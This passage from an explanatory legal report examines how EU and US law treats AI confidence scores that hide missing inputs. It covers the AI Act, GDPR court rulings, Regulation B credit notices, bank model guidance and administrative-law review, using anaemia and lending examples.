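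Separate federal rules for certified health record systems require suppliers to disclose information about predictive tools, including tools that FDA doesn't regulate. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues against removing these disclosures, because much of the AI entering hospitals falls outside FDA's authority. A clinic could learn from the disclosures how the anaemia software works in general, but the doctor would need a message with the patient's result to know that her ferritin value is missing.

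### Accuracy and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but most of its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. National Law Review gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement
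- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The clinic's software probably belongs to the second group. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least the second-lowest risk class. A system already on the market when the requirements start may have longer to comply, because the Act has a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarifies the scope of this period.

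Article 13 covers the information that the provider, usually the developer, gives to the organisation using the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the system to be transparent enough for that organisation to understand the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the input data the system needs.

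Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no minimum. It also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its environment, such as a failed link to a laboratory. Neither article expressly requires calibration.

The vendor could meet the demand for an accuracy figure by reporting 94%, which is correct but doesn't show that the software is weak without a ferritin result. The rest of Article 13 should make the vendor disclose this weakness, because a missing blood result is easy to foresee. But the vendor can put the warning in the instructions, which the doctor may never have read. Even if the clinic then knows about the weakness, the doctor might not know that this patient's ferritin result is missing.

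Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The clinic's doctor can ignore the recommendation with one click, but a score of 94% gives no reason to do so, and the option to override doesn't reveal that the system filled in a missing blood result without telling the doctor. A regulator might reasonably treat the filled-in result as an anomaly that the doctor must be able to see.

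A European clinic that wants protection before August 2028 could use its contract to require the vendor to show missing inputs beside the score and to report accuracy without each important input, which would have revealed the 70% figure.

### Explanations for the person affected in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system. The right covers decisions based on most Annex III systems, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused borrower might learn that the lender had no record of their income, but the lender could leave that out by saying only that the system "assessed your finances". The anaemia patient probably has no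 right under Article 86, because her clinic's software is a medical device and not an Annex III system.

Whether Article 86 applies yet is also debatable. It is outside the chapter with the postponed requirements, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, which suggests that the right already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

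A refused borrower has a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions, it generally gives the person safeguards, such as the rights to have a human step in and to contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

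The EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023 who owes these duties when one company calculates a score and another uses it. After her bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

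The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid explaining the score because it hadn't refused the loan, and the bank often couldn't explain it because it hadn't done the calculation. An employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't necessarily exempt the score from Article 22.

In February 2025, the court decided what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain a result by telling the person how different data would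 have changed it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

This kind of explanation would suit the lending version of the test case. Suppose an agency reports a 94% chance that an applicant will miss payments, but has filled in an average income because her own record is missing. A good explanation would show that she would have passed with her real income. Even a poor one might lead her to ask which income the agency used. She can also request a copy of her personal data, which should show that her income record is missing. But she has to ask for all this, and it comes after she has been refused.

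The SCHUFA ruling less clearly applies to the anaemia patient. Her doctor might draw strongly on the 94%, but the ruling concerned credit, and a doctor who examines a patient uses more judgement than a bank that follows a cut-off. The patient can still ask for a copy of her data.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the US

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must either give specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be the principal ones and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. An opaque model therefore doesn't excuse a lender from explaining a refusal.

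These reasons might reveal a missing income record. "Unable to verify income" would tell the applicant exactly what to send. But filling in an average can make the gap disappear from the reasons as well as from the score. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 90 points:

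| Factor | Average applicant | This applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 (filled in) | 0 |
| Existing debt | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 105 | 70 | 35 |

The notice gives two reasons, a short credit history and high debt, and both are true. It doesn't mention income because the software gave her exactly the average, but her real income would have earned 65 points and brought her total to 95, enough for the loan. She might spend a year paying off debt when she only needed to submit a payslip.

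The lender could argue that this notice complies because it lists the factors that lowered the applicant's score most, but she could argue that the missing record was a principal reason for the refusal. When an application lacks information that the applicant can supply, Regulation B lets the lender ask for it before deciding, which is a better course. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors, which would help if the missing record should have been in the report.

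The notice doesn't have to include the model's error rate, so an applicant can receive accurate reasons from a model that is usually wrong about people like her.

### Model risk guidance for US banks

A bank's own staff are responsible for checking the model itself. In guidance dating from 2011, US bank supervisors asked banks to examine a model's design and data, monitor it in use, compare its results with outcomes, and have people who hadn't built it challenge it. Those checks could have shown that the lender's software performed badly without an income record.

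On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank supervisors replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* describes it as applying to those banks, which sounds like a firmer limit than the one in the official letter. The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

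The new guidance asks banks to match their checks to their size, complexity and model risk. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors can still act if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

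A careful bank would test its credit model with the income record missing and find the problem. Another might judge the model low-risk and never run that test, and supervisors wouldn't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance. Letting banks base their checks on their own judgment of risk saves work on models that hardly matter, but the bank that most underestimates its risk may also do the fewest checks.

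Patomak reports that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. If the bank replaced its credit model with a chatbot, the guidance would not cover the chatbot, even though its confidence would probably be harder to test. The bank would still have to give refused applicants specific reasons. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones, so the exclusion may not last.

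### Confident answers in government decisions

US administrative law limits what an agency can do with a confidence score, though it has no special rule about such scores. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", including those that ignore an important aspect of the problem or contradict the evidence. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, applied this test to AI in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026).

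Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit for ozone in the air. ChatGPT confidently recommended lowering it from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He argues that the agency couldn't lawfully adopt that limit based on that answer alone. The agency would still have to review the health evidence, compare the alternatives and explain its choice.

He doesn't object to agencies using AI. If a tool does a specific, repeated task, an agency can compare its results with outcomes or with human decisions. He thinks deliberately refusing to use a tool that has proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary. A recommendation for an ozone limit has no comparable record, because the agency sets basically one national standard for each pollutant. A tool's accuracy on other questions wouldn't validate that recommendation, so officials need grounds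 for the recommendation itself.

His main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used a language model to look for contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs that weren't "directly supporting patient care". The tool apparently marked critical safety equipment contracts for cancellation. The employee who wrote the code later admitted that it made mistakes and reportedly said he would never recommend running it and acting on its output.

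Coglianese expects courts to reject decisions that rest only on such answers. That seems right for a major regulation, which people with money and lawyers are likely to challenge. Court review offers less protection to someone who loses a small benefit and never appeals, as Robodebt showed in Australia.

Suppose a federal agency refuses the anaemia patient a disability payment because the software reports 94% confidence that iron tablets will cure her. If she sues and the inputs in the agency's file include no ferritin result, she can argue that the agency ignored an important part of the problem. But the law doesn't require the software to show that the result is missing when the official decides. If the file contains only the score, her lawyer has to get the inputs before making that argument.

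The Act also excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war, so a challenge to the report on the Chinese ship might have failed before a court considered the evidence about its cargo.
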